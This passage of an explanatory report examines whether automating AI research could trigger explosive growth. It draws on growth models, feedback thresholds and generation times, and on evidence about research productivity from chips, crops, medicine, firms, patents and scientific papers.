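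Many models make the less strict assumption that plentiful AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. Suppose AI contributes 75 per cent of research effort, in the sense that 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.75 per cent to effort. If r is 1.2, multiplying it by 0.75 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. Growth accelerates only if the AI share is above 83 per cent, which is still short of full automation. If r is 0.7, growth doesn't accelerate even with full automation.

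It matters which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, because they give opposite answers for a laboratory that has automated 90 per cent of its work. Under the strict assumption, the laboratory soon reaches a fixed limit, but under the looser one it is already past the threshold if r is 1.2. Computing power for experiments raises the same problem, since it too may be essential to research.

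Automation may also improve only some parts of a technology. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs two processes, each using 50 units of compute. Suppose AI research cuts the compute needed for one of them a hundredfold. The total falls from 100 to 50.5, slightly less than a twofold gain, and further work on that process achieves almost nothing. Other improvements have a low limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use of the chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and stalls when the easily automated parts are done. Their apple-picking model also produces growth spurts, but the ones described here result from how a technology's parts fit together.

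### Several fields and their earnings

The single-technology model also leaves out feedback that would strengthen an explosion. AI software runs on chips, and AI systems could help design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. Higher output would also pay for more chips and research. This feedback could make growth accelerate even if better software alone could not.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of sectors whose discoveries make research in other sectors more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They express this condition using a matrix, in which each entry is how strongly a 1 per cent increase in one technology or input raises the rate at which another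 accumulates. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

With only two sectors, one can do an equivalent test by hand. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software leads, through the research it makes possible, to a further 0.7 per cent improvement in software and 0.5 per cent in chips. A 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.4 per cent in chips and 0.5 per cent in software. Alone, each sector would slow down. Software falls short of self-sustaining growth by 0.3 and chips by 0.6, and these shortfalls multiply to 0.18. The two cross-effects multiply to 0.25. Because 0.25 is larger than 0.18, the two sectors together accelerate. If the cross-effects were each 0.4 instead of 0.5, their product would be 0.16 and both sectors would slow down.

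The same algebra applies to rival companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes companies that copy one another's methods, hire from the same pool of staff and use some of the same tools. An advance at one can speed up a second, whose results then help the first. AI capability may therefore accelerate across the industry even if no company's own feedback loop is strong enough to cause acceleration by itself. A regulator who inspected each company separately could find nothing alarming and miss the industry-wide acceleration.

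Economic feedback can also drive growth, because better AI earns money to buy more computers and data. Cunningham and colleagues, who apply the network model to this case, add up the strengths of three loops. The first is the familiar one, in which better algorithms raise capability and greater capability improves algorithms. In the second, extra output pays for training compute and data, which raise capability without any new algorithm. In the third, it pays for the computers on which experiments and AI researchers run. If the loops have strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, they add up to 1.1 and growth accelerates, although none of them could sustain it alone. Output can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm, so the economic loops can begin long before AI has any visible effect on the economy.

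This calculation assumes that 1 per cent more output eventually gives 1 per cent more computers and data. Factories and power stations might not keep up with a sudden boom, which would make this feedback through spending weaker or slower than the model implies.

Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. We would expect this from Jones's equation, since machines that copy themselves need no new discoveries, while machines that only do research still face the fishing-out effect.

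Davidson and Halperin's team also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 per cent automated, the model reached a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advanced fast enough.

The simulation needs surprisingly little automation outside software. But it starts with software research fully automated and doesn't estimate when that will happen. The result also depends on returns to research following recent trends after AI takes over. If they don't, the model's combined feedback could fall below 1. The six years are better read as an indication of how fast growth becomes when that feedback is somewhat above 1 than as a forecast of a date.

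### The time round the loop

In Jones's equation, improvement is continuous, and every tiny gain in efficiency immediately raises research effort. In practice, someone has to find each improvement, test it, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of one cycle the *generation time* and argues that modellers have neglected it.

He compares the process to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Nobody hears such short steps, and a continuous model works well enough, but in AI research a step can take months.

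If capability improves in steps with a fixed generation time, it never reaches infinity, however large the gains become. Suppose that capability starts at 2 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. In a continuous model, it reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If the improvement comes in steps one unit long, capability goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite because each step adds a finite amount and there are only finitely many steps before any given date.

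Ord shows that a singularity occurs only if generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and capability keeps growing without limit from one generation to the next. As with doubling times, halving the generation time at every step is quick enough, but a sequence of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on is not. If the times shrink quickly enough, even adding the same amount of capability each generation would lead to infinite capability in a finite time.

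A shrinking *doubling* time is not enough. In the example with steps, capability doubles faster and faster because each step brings a bigger gain, but every step still takes the same amount of time.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main phase of training takes months. AI can revise a scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work) in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He finds it plausible that research would speed up until generation times reached some minimum. If each generation then improved AI by the same percentage, progress would settle into a new, faster exponential trend before flattening out as AI approached some limit.

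This objection is strong against a literal singularity but weaker against an intelligence explosion in the broader sense. Jones's equation remains a fair approximation as long as one pass through the feedback loop takes much less time than a doubling of software efficiency. In the example with an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the doubling time shrinks to six months once software is 64 times as efficient as at first, and to one month after about a 3-million-fold gain. The equation therefore breaks down early if the loop takes around six months, but only after an enormous amount of progress if it takes a few days.

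Ord warns that speeding up research tenfold, with no further acceleration, would give ten years of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training phase and the reinforcement learning that follows. Estimates of r can't replace this information because r doesn't measure how long the loop takes.

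### What needs measuring

The models don't supply the value of r or the strength of the feedback. r is usually estimated by dividing technology's past growth rate by that of research effort. If algorithms improved by 60 per cent a year while research inputs grew by 40 per cent, r would be roughly 1.4 using continuous growth rates. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this inference but questions it because of limits on how much research can proceed in parallel. Data from a period of steady growth also give only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values, so they can't be used to work out how fast an explosion would go.

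Near the threshold, a small error in r can change the long-run forecast. With a λ of 1 and a first doubling of one year, software becomes 32 times as efficient in 4.4 years if r is 1.1, and in 5.9 years if r is 0.9. Efficiency eventually goes to infinity in the first case, while its growth slows indefinitely in the second, but an observer with noisy data could easily confuse the two for the first few years. Which side of the threshold AI is on also makes less difference to those years than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest.

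Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation. Growth might accelerate for six doublings and then meet a bottleneck, or start slowly and speed up once AI can do some crucial task. Growth may also accelerate without ever becoming infinite, for example if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall.

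Another uncertainty is what A measures. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate includes only the narrow ones, because only those feed back into AI research. AI could become very good at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, and improve much less at tasks without them. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not help today's AI systems master work that can't be scored automatically. The cost of training could fall sharply while a company's models got no better at running a business.

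## Industry case studies of research productivity

Twenty years after Charles Jones published his equation, he and three other economists measured how quickly research gets harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2020, first circulated as a working paper in 2017) compares research effort with results for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. The economists concluded that research productivity is falling sharply almost everywhere. We can calculate from their figures that r is about 5 for chips but only about 0.3 for the whole economy.

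### How the study counts researchers and results

Bloom and his co-authors wanted to test the assumption, standard in growth models at the time, that research productivity stays constant. Research productivity is a technology's growth rate divided by research effort, so they had to measure both.

To measure research effort, they usually divided spending on research and development by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call "effective researchers". If an industry hires its best people first, the weaker ones it hires later earn less and so count for less.

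A constant number of effective researchers can mean the same staff with far more equipment and materials, as Matt Clancy explains in an OECD chapter, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*. Suppose, with all sums adjusted for inflation, that an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on wages, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years. The other half pays for equipment and materials, and $40 million buys about four times as much of these as $10 million did.

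That is a reasonable way to measure effort in a growing economy, but the results don't transfer directly to AI, because a company that runs more AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers doesn't get more equipment for each of them. Values of r from these industries therefore probably overstate what such a workforce could achieve.

The choice of wage matters less. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, graduate pay understates wage growth for workers of a given ability, and the study overstated the growth in research effort. In an *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues repeated most of the calculations with wages that grew one percentage point faster each year, and again with GDP per person in place of wages. For the whole economy, the annual fall in research productivity shrank from about 5 per cent to a little over 4. For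 chips, it shrank from 6.8 per cent to 5.8 with faster wage growth and 5.6 with GDP per person.

### Chips

The number of transistors on a computer's main processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a regularity known as Moore's Law. This is continuous growth of 35 per cent a year. Bloom and his co-authors treated that rate as constant and added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they estimated the share of research devoted to semiconductors from the share of patents that concerned them.

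Research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculate that research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the extra researchers would have cut the time it took for the number of transistors to double from two years to about six weeks.

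The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose spending is counted. It is 8-fold if each firm's spending is weighted by its semiconductor patents, 26-fold on a broader measure, and 347-fold if only Intel's spending is counted. The last figure is the least informative, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research.

### Crops, medicine and firms

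American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For each crop, the study compares the percentage growth in yield per acre with two measures of research spending, one covering only plant breeding and the other covering crop protection as well. Between 1969 and 2009, research productivity for corn fell by 9.9 per cent a year on one measure and 6.2 per cent on the other. For soybeans and wheat, it fell by between 3.3 and 7.3 per cent a year. For cotton, it fell by 3.4 per cent a year on one measure but rose by 1.3 per cent on the other.

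Part of this decline may come from a farming problem that doesn't affect algorithms. Pests and diseases adapt, so some agricultural research goes into keeping yields from falling, which adds to research effort but not to measured output.

In medicine, the simplest measure of output is the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year. The drug industry's research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was 5-fold lower than in 1970. This measure counts minor and major drugs equally, so Bloom and his co-authors also looked at particular diseases. For each disease, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided that figure by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on the disease.

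Estimates of the decline in research productivity vary widely with the disease and the measure used. Between 1975 and 2006, productivity for all cancers fell by an average of 0.6 per cent a year when measured per publication, but by 5.7 per cent when measured per trial. For breast cancer, the figures were 6.1 and 10.1 per cent. Cancer research became considerably more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. Research in a field can evidently get easier for a while, perhaps because an early discovery opens up many others.

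To test whether these cases were typical, the study examined publicly traded American companies. It started with 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980 and compared each firm's spending with growth in its sales, market value, employment or sales per employee. Among the 469 firms with data across three decades, research effort rose on average by a factor of 3.8, while research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of 9.2. Only 12 per cent of these firms became more productive at research. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) repeated the analysis for firms in China and Germany and also found diminishing returns.

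Sales are a poor measure of technology, though. A young company that doubles its sales in two years will eventually slow down, even if its research is as productive as ever. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, on the grounds that innovation can't have caused the decline. When Bloom and his co-authors included those firms and counted any growth below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, the sample more than doubled to 986 firms and research productivity still fell by 10.3 per cent a year. Economists with access to census records have since challenged the firm-level decline.

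### The whole economy

For the United States as a whole, the measure of research output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain. The measure of research effort is investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research but also includes software, books, music and films.

Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth for the remaining factor of less than two. The annual decline in productivity is 5.3 per cent in the study's summary and 5.1 per cent in another passage. At that rate, productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

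Research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, although it rose slightly for a decade when productivity growth recovered in the 1990s. The decline is similar or larger when the count of researchers includes other rich countries, or China and Russia as well.

### From research productivity to r

In Jones's equation with λ set to 1, research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of β. For chips, the rates are 6.8% and 35% a year, so β is about 0.2. Since r is 1/β when λ is 1, r is about 5. Dividing output growth by effort growth gives the same r, because chips improved at a steady rate.

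For the whole economy, technology grew by about 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year, so β is more than 3 and r is about 0.3. Dividing the same technology growth by the 4.3 per cent growth in research effort gives an r of 0.35. The two estimates of r differ slightly because growth slowed.

The following table uses the estimates of β in the 2017 paper. The ranges for crops come from the two measures of research spending.

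| Case | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistor count | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Cotton, measure with a fall | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
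| Firms, sales | 3 decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, market value | 3 decades | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, employment | 3 decades | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, sales per employee | 3 decades | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Cotton has no meaningful r on the other measure, because research became easier. The study gives no β for medicine, where output is a number of drugs or years rather than a percentage, so the result would depend on the unit.

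Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy. Bloom and his co-authors attribute this to the industry's research spending, which grew faster than the rest of the economy's because demand for better chips was so strong. When a technology improves at a steady rate, research productivity has to fall exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever the value of r. The halving time of research productivity therefore reflects how fast funders raised their budgets, and we can't infer from it alone how fast problems got harder.

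Steady growth requires about 15 per cent more research effort each time chip technology doubles, but more than ten times as much each time economy-wide technology doubles. If each doubling of the technology also doubled research effort, then with the β for chips, each doubling would take about 43 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took two years, the technology level would reach infinity in 4.7 years. With the β for the whole economy, each doubling would take more than five times as long as the last.

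Chips, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, have an r five times the threshold for an explosion. Chip progress still did not explode, because people did the research and doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of researchers. Falling research productivity therefore can't by itself rule out an explosion in AI.

Several things make an r of 5 look high, and it is not a forecast for AI. Progress in other sciences helped chip makers, but the count of effort includes only their own industry. Such spillovers inflate r, although Bloom and his co-authors rightly say they can't explain a fall in research productivity. An AI company that automated only its own research would not speed up the help it gets from materials science. Counting transistors also overstates progress if a chip with twice as many is less than twice as useful. When output is measured by productivity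 growth in semiconductor manufacturing instead, the appendix gives a β of 0.3 for both alternative wage series, or an r of about 3.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, say that the results for Moore's Law are not robust. The size of the decline is uncertain, but r is above 1 on all the study's measures of effort. It is about 7 on the measure with the smallest decline and 2.6 for Intel alone.

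Bloom and his co-authors set λ to 1, mainly because measuring effort by spending already gives less weight to less able researchers, and partly because economists don't agree on any other value. A lower λ would imply a smaller β, but it wouldn't change r as long as growth is steady, because r is then output growth divided by effort growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes the findings as consistent with positive values of both β and λ.

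### Whether exponential growth is the right benchmark

Most critics accept that research effort has risen but object to what the study counts as an idea. The study defines ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why that should be the benchmark.

Guzey and his co-authors show that the same data on computer chips can imply rising or falling research productivity, depending on how an idea is defined. Engineers added more than a million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed *number* of transistors, but fell by a factor of 18 if an idea adds a fixed *percentage*.

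They also object that the study changes its definition of research productivity to suit each field. It uses absolute gains for medicine because life expectancy rose in a straight line, but percentage growth for crops, even though yields also rose in roughly a straight line. They calculate that medical research productivity would fall about 1.9-fold if measured by percentage gains in life expectancy, and rise 1.2-fold under a logarithmic definition. They argue that choosing a unit in which progress looks steady makes the result depend only on the number of researchers.

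Bloom and his co-authors had partly conceded the point. They called their definition a convenient one and suggested that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. They chose the definition because growth theory uses percentages, and they wanted to test its assumption that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth. The definition is sound for that purpose, but it doesn't justify telling the public that new ideas in general are harder to find. They also used a different unit for medicine, which makes those results hard to compare with the rest.

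The critics' benchmark, in which a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount each year, is more useful for assessing an intelligence explosion. It corresponds to a β of 1, which is the threshold between accelerating and slowing growth if λ is also 1 and research effort grows in proportion to the level of technology. In that case, growth accelerates if absolute gains per researcher rise as the technology improves, and slows if they fall.

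Only chips clearly pass this test. Corn yields grew by about 70 per cent over the study's four decades, so measuring gains in bushels instead of percentages makes little difference. Absolute gains per effective researcher still fell between 7-fold and 30-fold, depending on the measure of spending. For the whole economy, technology grew a little more than threefold, and absolute gains per researcher fell roughly 12-fold.

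Clancy's analysis of corn gives a more favourable result. Total American research on agriculture stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That would mean β and r are both 1, although he warns that the real calculations are less simple. His result differs because research spending on corn grew faster than research spending on agriculture as a whole. For the productivity of the whole farm sector, the appendix implies an r of 0.6 to 0.7 with American research spending and just under 0.4 with global spending. Estimates for farming therefore range from 0.14 to 1, depending on whose research one counts, and none is clearly above the threshold.

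### Whether the cases are representative

Guzey and his co-authors also doubt that case studies can show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find. An economist a century ago might have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and would have learned nothing about transistors. Each technology may run into diminishing returns while new ones keep appearing. They quote an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in which Nicholas Bloom agreed that individual areas slow down and said the question was whether enough new fields replace them.

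Bloom and his co-authors answer this objection with figures for the whole economy. Suppose no technology can improve and all growth comes from inventing new ones. If inventing them were no harder than before, 23 times as many researchers should have produced 23 times the growth, but growth did not rise at all. Bloom and his co-authors admit that all the extra researchers might have gone into improving old technologies while the number inventing new ones stayed constant, but they consider this unlikely. Clancy adds that measures such as years of life saved already include changes of technology, since medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy and gene therapy, and that a firm seeking profit doesn't care whether a technology is new or old.

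Guzey and his co-authors call total factor productivity, the economy-wide measure, a "terrible" gauge of innovation. Clancy, who is more sympathetic to the study, agrees that productivity can change for reasons other than innovation. He cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who traced part of the slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often. If productivity statistics miss a lot of technological progress, r for the whole economy is higher than 0.3. But the error would have to be very large to matter here, because r would reach 1 only if technology had grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s, nearly three times as fast as the statistics show.

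The chip case has the opposite problem. Economists study transistors because they improved so much, and a list of famous successes will contain a larger share of high values of r than technology as a whole. Guzey and his co-authors note that there is no evidence of exponential growth in the number of gears or vacuum tubes. AI software might belong among the successes, but one can't assume so just because it runs on chips. Clancy reports Henry Kressel's argument that transistor count understates progress in chips, because a lot of research goes into other qualities such as energy efficiency. Counting those improvements would raise r further.

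### Harder ideas and stagnation

In *Draft for comment*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that growth can stay steady if research effort keeps rising. The United States went from fewer than 200,000 research scientists and engineers in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987 without any comparable increase in growth. This conflicts with the growth model of the economist Paul Romer, in which constant effort is enough, so that the few gentleman scientists and eccentric inventors of 200 years ago could have kept growth going at the same rate ever since.

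Crawford also recounts a calculation by Romer that covers a much longer period. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2 per cent a year for the previous thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to live on. So growth must have been much slower for most of that time, and it has accelerated over the centuries. If discoveries were getting harder throughout, growth in the number of people looking for them must have more than made up for it.

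Bloom and his co-authors accept this too. They compare the economy to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run faster and faster to stay in place, and suggest that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the recent slowdown in productivity.

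## Evidence from firms, patents and scientific papers

Industry case studies infer the supply of ideas from growth in crop yields, sales or productivity, so an idea that nobody adopts is not counted. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop better and better seeds that farmers are too cautious to buy. Yields stagnate, so the breeders' research looks unproductive.

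In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately examined how many patents firms get for their research spending and how much firms grow when they get more patents. They found that neither relationship has weakened since the 1970s.

### From research spending to patents

The team matched confidential US Census Bureau records, which cover nearly all private employers outside farming, to American patents from 1977 onwards. They measured patenting in three ways. The first is the number of patents granted. The second is the number of citations those patents receive from other firms' patents in their first five years. The third is the number of "breakthroughs", patents that score in the top 5 per cent of all patents since 1836 for wording that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

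Research spending rose 2.9-fold over the four decades, after adjusting for consumer prices, while sales per worker grew no faster than before. Bloom and colleagues found the same puzzle. But patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Citations per dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell back, but ended above their initial level.

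Patents per dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market. Earlier researchers often studied these companies because their accounts are public, and Bloom and colleagues drew their sample of firms from them. But listed companies' share of American patents has shrunk from 63 to 55 per cent. Manufacturers, the other traditional subject of innovation research, received 78 per cent of firms' patents in the 1970s and 30 per cent in the 2010s. So part of the apparent decline comes from studying firms that now receive a smaller share of patents.

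Fort and colleagues also estimated an elasticity, because the average return to research can rise even while the last dollar spent achieves less. They compared each firm with itself over time, measuring research as a running total of past spending that loses 15 per cent of its value every year. In the late 1970s, 10 per cent more research went with about 2.5 per cent more patents, an elasticity of 0.26. By the 2010s, it went with about 5 per cent more, an elasticity of 0.48 according to their text or 0.51 according to their full results. For breakthroughs, the elasticity rose from 0.16 to 0.38, though with wide margins of error.

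Surveys of research spending miss many firms, so the team repeated the analysis using the wages firms paid in research laboratories, in professional and management offices, and in total. Nearly all the elasticities were flat or rising. These are correlations, and a firm with a promising new technology may both spend more and patent more. But that could explain a rising elasticity only if such opportunities had become more important over time, which would be odd if ideas were running out.

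One result fits the pessimistic view better. The team estimated a common component, which is how many patents firms obtained in each five-year period after allowing for their research inputs. It fell steadily in only two of 18 versions of the calculation, but one of the two is the most obvious version, which compares patents granted with research spending. In that version, patents grew much more slowly than spending and the estimated elasticities would predict. The fall is hard to interpret by itself, because a higher estimate of the elasticity tends to produce a lower estimate of the common component.

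The starting date may also make the results look too favorable. Economists in the 1980s and 1990s had found patents per researcher falling, and a study of 128 firms between 1968 and 1974 found a falling elasticity. Fort and colleagues' data begin just after these declines, so their results can't show whether research became less productive over the century as a whole.

### From patents to growth

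To test whether ideas still lead to growth, the team compared the growth of each firm's collection of patents with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose patent collections grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. In between, it peaked at 4.7 points in the mid-1980s and fell to 2.3 in the mid-1990s, but there is no sign of an overall decline.

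When they looked at total sales growth instead and allowed for changes in the number of employees, the relationship was much weaker, at between 0.2 and 1 point. It didn't fade over time either. Patenting firms' sales grew by 70 percentage points between 1977 and 2017, and growth in patents predicts 19 of those points, or just over a quarter.

Something else must therefore have held growth back. After allowing for patents, employment, size and age, Fort and colleagues found that firms in general grew more slowly from the early 2000s. They can't identify the cause, which affected patenting firms generally, but they suspect that ideas spread less easily between firms. They also note that many American firms now design products at home and make them abroad, so American sales records may miss some of the benefit.

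Goldschlag and Ozimek, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organisation, add two more possible causes: slower growth in the supply of labour, which has contributed to a fall in the start-up rate, and lobbying by established companies. An article in Asterisk attributes the problem to markets that no longer shift business to the best firms. It cites work by Ryan Decker and others which found that firms' own productivity kept growing while less productive firms gained market share. The effect can be large. If two firms have equal sales and productivity levels of 100 and 200, their average productivity is 150. If both improve by 10 per cent, the average rises to 165. But if the better firm's share of sales also drops to 40 per cent, the average is only 154, and most of the improvement does not appear in the national statistics.

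Goldschlag and Ozimek conclude that millions of AI researchers might not produce an economic boom, because a shortage of ideas was never the main constraint. This is a reasonable warning about GDP, but it applies much less to an AI company that improves its own software, since the company can use a better training method without having to sell it. Research must yield usable ideas for either kind of feedback, but those ideas need to sell only when the feedback runs through revenue rather than software.

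Another reason more patents haven't brought faster growth is that a firm needs more and more new patents each year to keep enlarging its collection by the same percentage. This narrows the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticities predict more patents each year, which need not mean faster percentage growth. They do report that the growth rate of the total stock of American patents rose over the period, with large swings. But research spending nearly tripled, so the growth rate would also have needed to nearly triple to keep research productivity, measured as percentage growth per unit of effort, constant.

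### Whether patents have kept their value

These results mean little if firms now patent trivial things. Companies may also have become more willing to file, or patent examiners more lenient, and either change would raise patents per dollar without more invention.

The citation and breakthrough measures only partly guard against this. When firms file more patents, there are more patents to cite earlier ones, so citation counts can rise even if quality doesn't. The breakthrough measure removes each year's average before ranking patents, so the ranking would hardly change if every patent became 20 per cent less original. This makes the measure poor at comparing one generation of patents with another, although it is good at finding the outstanding patents of a given year.

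The link with growth is better evidence. If patents had become trivial, the growth advantage of firms that accumulated them should have shrunk, and it didn't. However, Asterisk reports that in the 2025 version of the study, the average patent has lost value, as measured by the jump in a company's share price when it receives a patent. The essay interprets this as markets rewarding good technology less. It could equally mean that the technology has become less useful, because a share price reflects both how useful an invention is and how much of the profit its owner can keep.

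Fort and colleagues' 2025 draft reached much the same conclusion about high-quality patents as the later version, finding little evidence of a decline common to all firms. But many firms prefer secrecy to patents, and the team concedes that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. This is a serious gap in the evidence for AI, because a company can keep a new training method secret.

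### Whether one firm's gain is another's loss

Comparisons between firms can also overstate how much inventions add to the economy, because some of an inventor's gains come from its rivals. Suppose two firms each sell $100 million worth of goods. One patents a better product and its sales rise to $110 million, while its rival's fall to $95 million. The inventor now sells $15 million more than its rival, but their combined sales have risen by only $5 million. If inventions increasingly took business from rivals, economists would see a strong link between patents and growth at individual firms but weak growth overall, which is roughly what Fort and colleagues found.

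Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, offer evidence that returns to research have risen in manufacturing. They combined Census surveys of research spending with over 670,000 yearly records from factories between 1976 and 2018, and measured how a factory's productivity varied with its owner's research spending in the previous year. Spending 10 per cent more on research was associated with about 0.1 per cent higher productivity up to 1991, and almost 0.2 per cent higher from 2008. The increase in this association was almost the same when they used only the variation in spending that tax credits would predict, so it probably isn't just a result of successful firms spending more on research.

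Ando and colleagues also calculated how much extra revenue a firm earned each year from an extra dollar's worth of accumulated research. Under the common assumption that research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, this return rose from 9 to 24 per cent. Firms should keep spending on research until the return falls to the cost, so a higher return suggests a higher cost. But interest rates fell, tax treatment became more generous, and scientists' pay fell slightly relative to other wages, all of which should have lowered the cost. They inferred that research was going out of date faster.

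To check this, the team looked at how firms respond when their rivals do more research. Firms tend to cut their own research, and this effect has grown. The team used its size to estimate that research lost about 12 per cent of its value each year in the first period and 32 per cent in the last. The estimates are imprecise and dipped to 8 per cent in the 1990s. But the overall increase is large enough to account for the higher returns, so returns after allowing for obsolescence may not have changed.

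One of their examples is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program launched in 1979. More than 18 competitors were soon developing new features, and in 1983 Lotus released a design that took over the market. Lotus gained largely at VisiCalc's expense, but customers kept the benefit of a better spreadsheet. This kind of obsolescence destroys the value of research to its owner without destroying knowledge. It harms growth less directly. Ando and colleagues argue that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of useful research within firms. In a companion paper, *Is R&D rivalry slowing the growth of productive firms?* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang find that firms also expand more cautiously after a gain in productivity when rivals might soon overtake them.

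Ando and colleagues also ask why managers would keep raising research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year. This objection is weaker than it seems, because strong demand led chip makers to keep raising their budgets for decades while their research productivity fell.

### Disruptive papers and patents

Scientific papers have no sales, so researchers have to judge their importance in other ways. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to see whether new work replaces earlier work or builds on it.

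Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the works in its reference list. If it builds on its predecessors, later authors should cite both. The formula is:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If, within five years, six later works cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The index runs from −1 for work that purely consolidates to 1 for work that purely disrupts.

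Park and his co-authors found that the average disruption index for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. For patents, it fell by between 79 and 92 per cent from 1980 to 2010. The number of highly disruptive works hardly changed, but the average fell because a growing number of other papers and patents scored close to zero.

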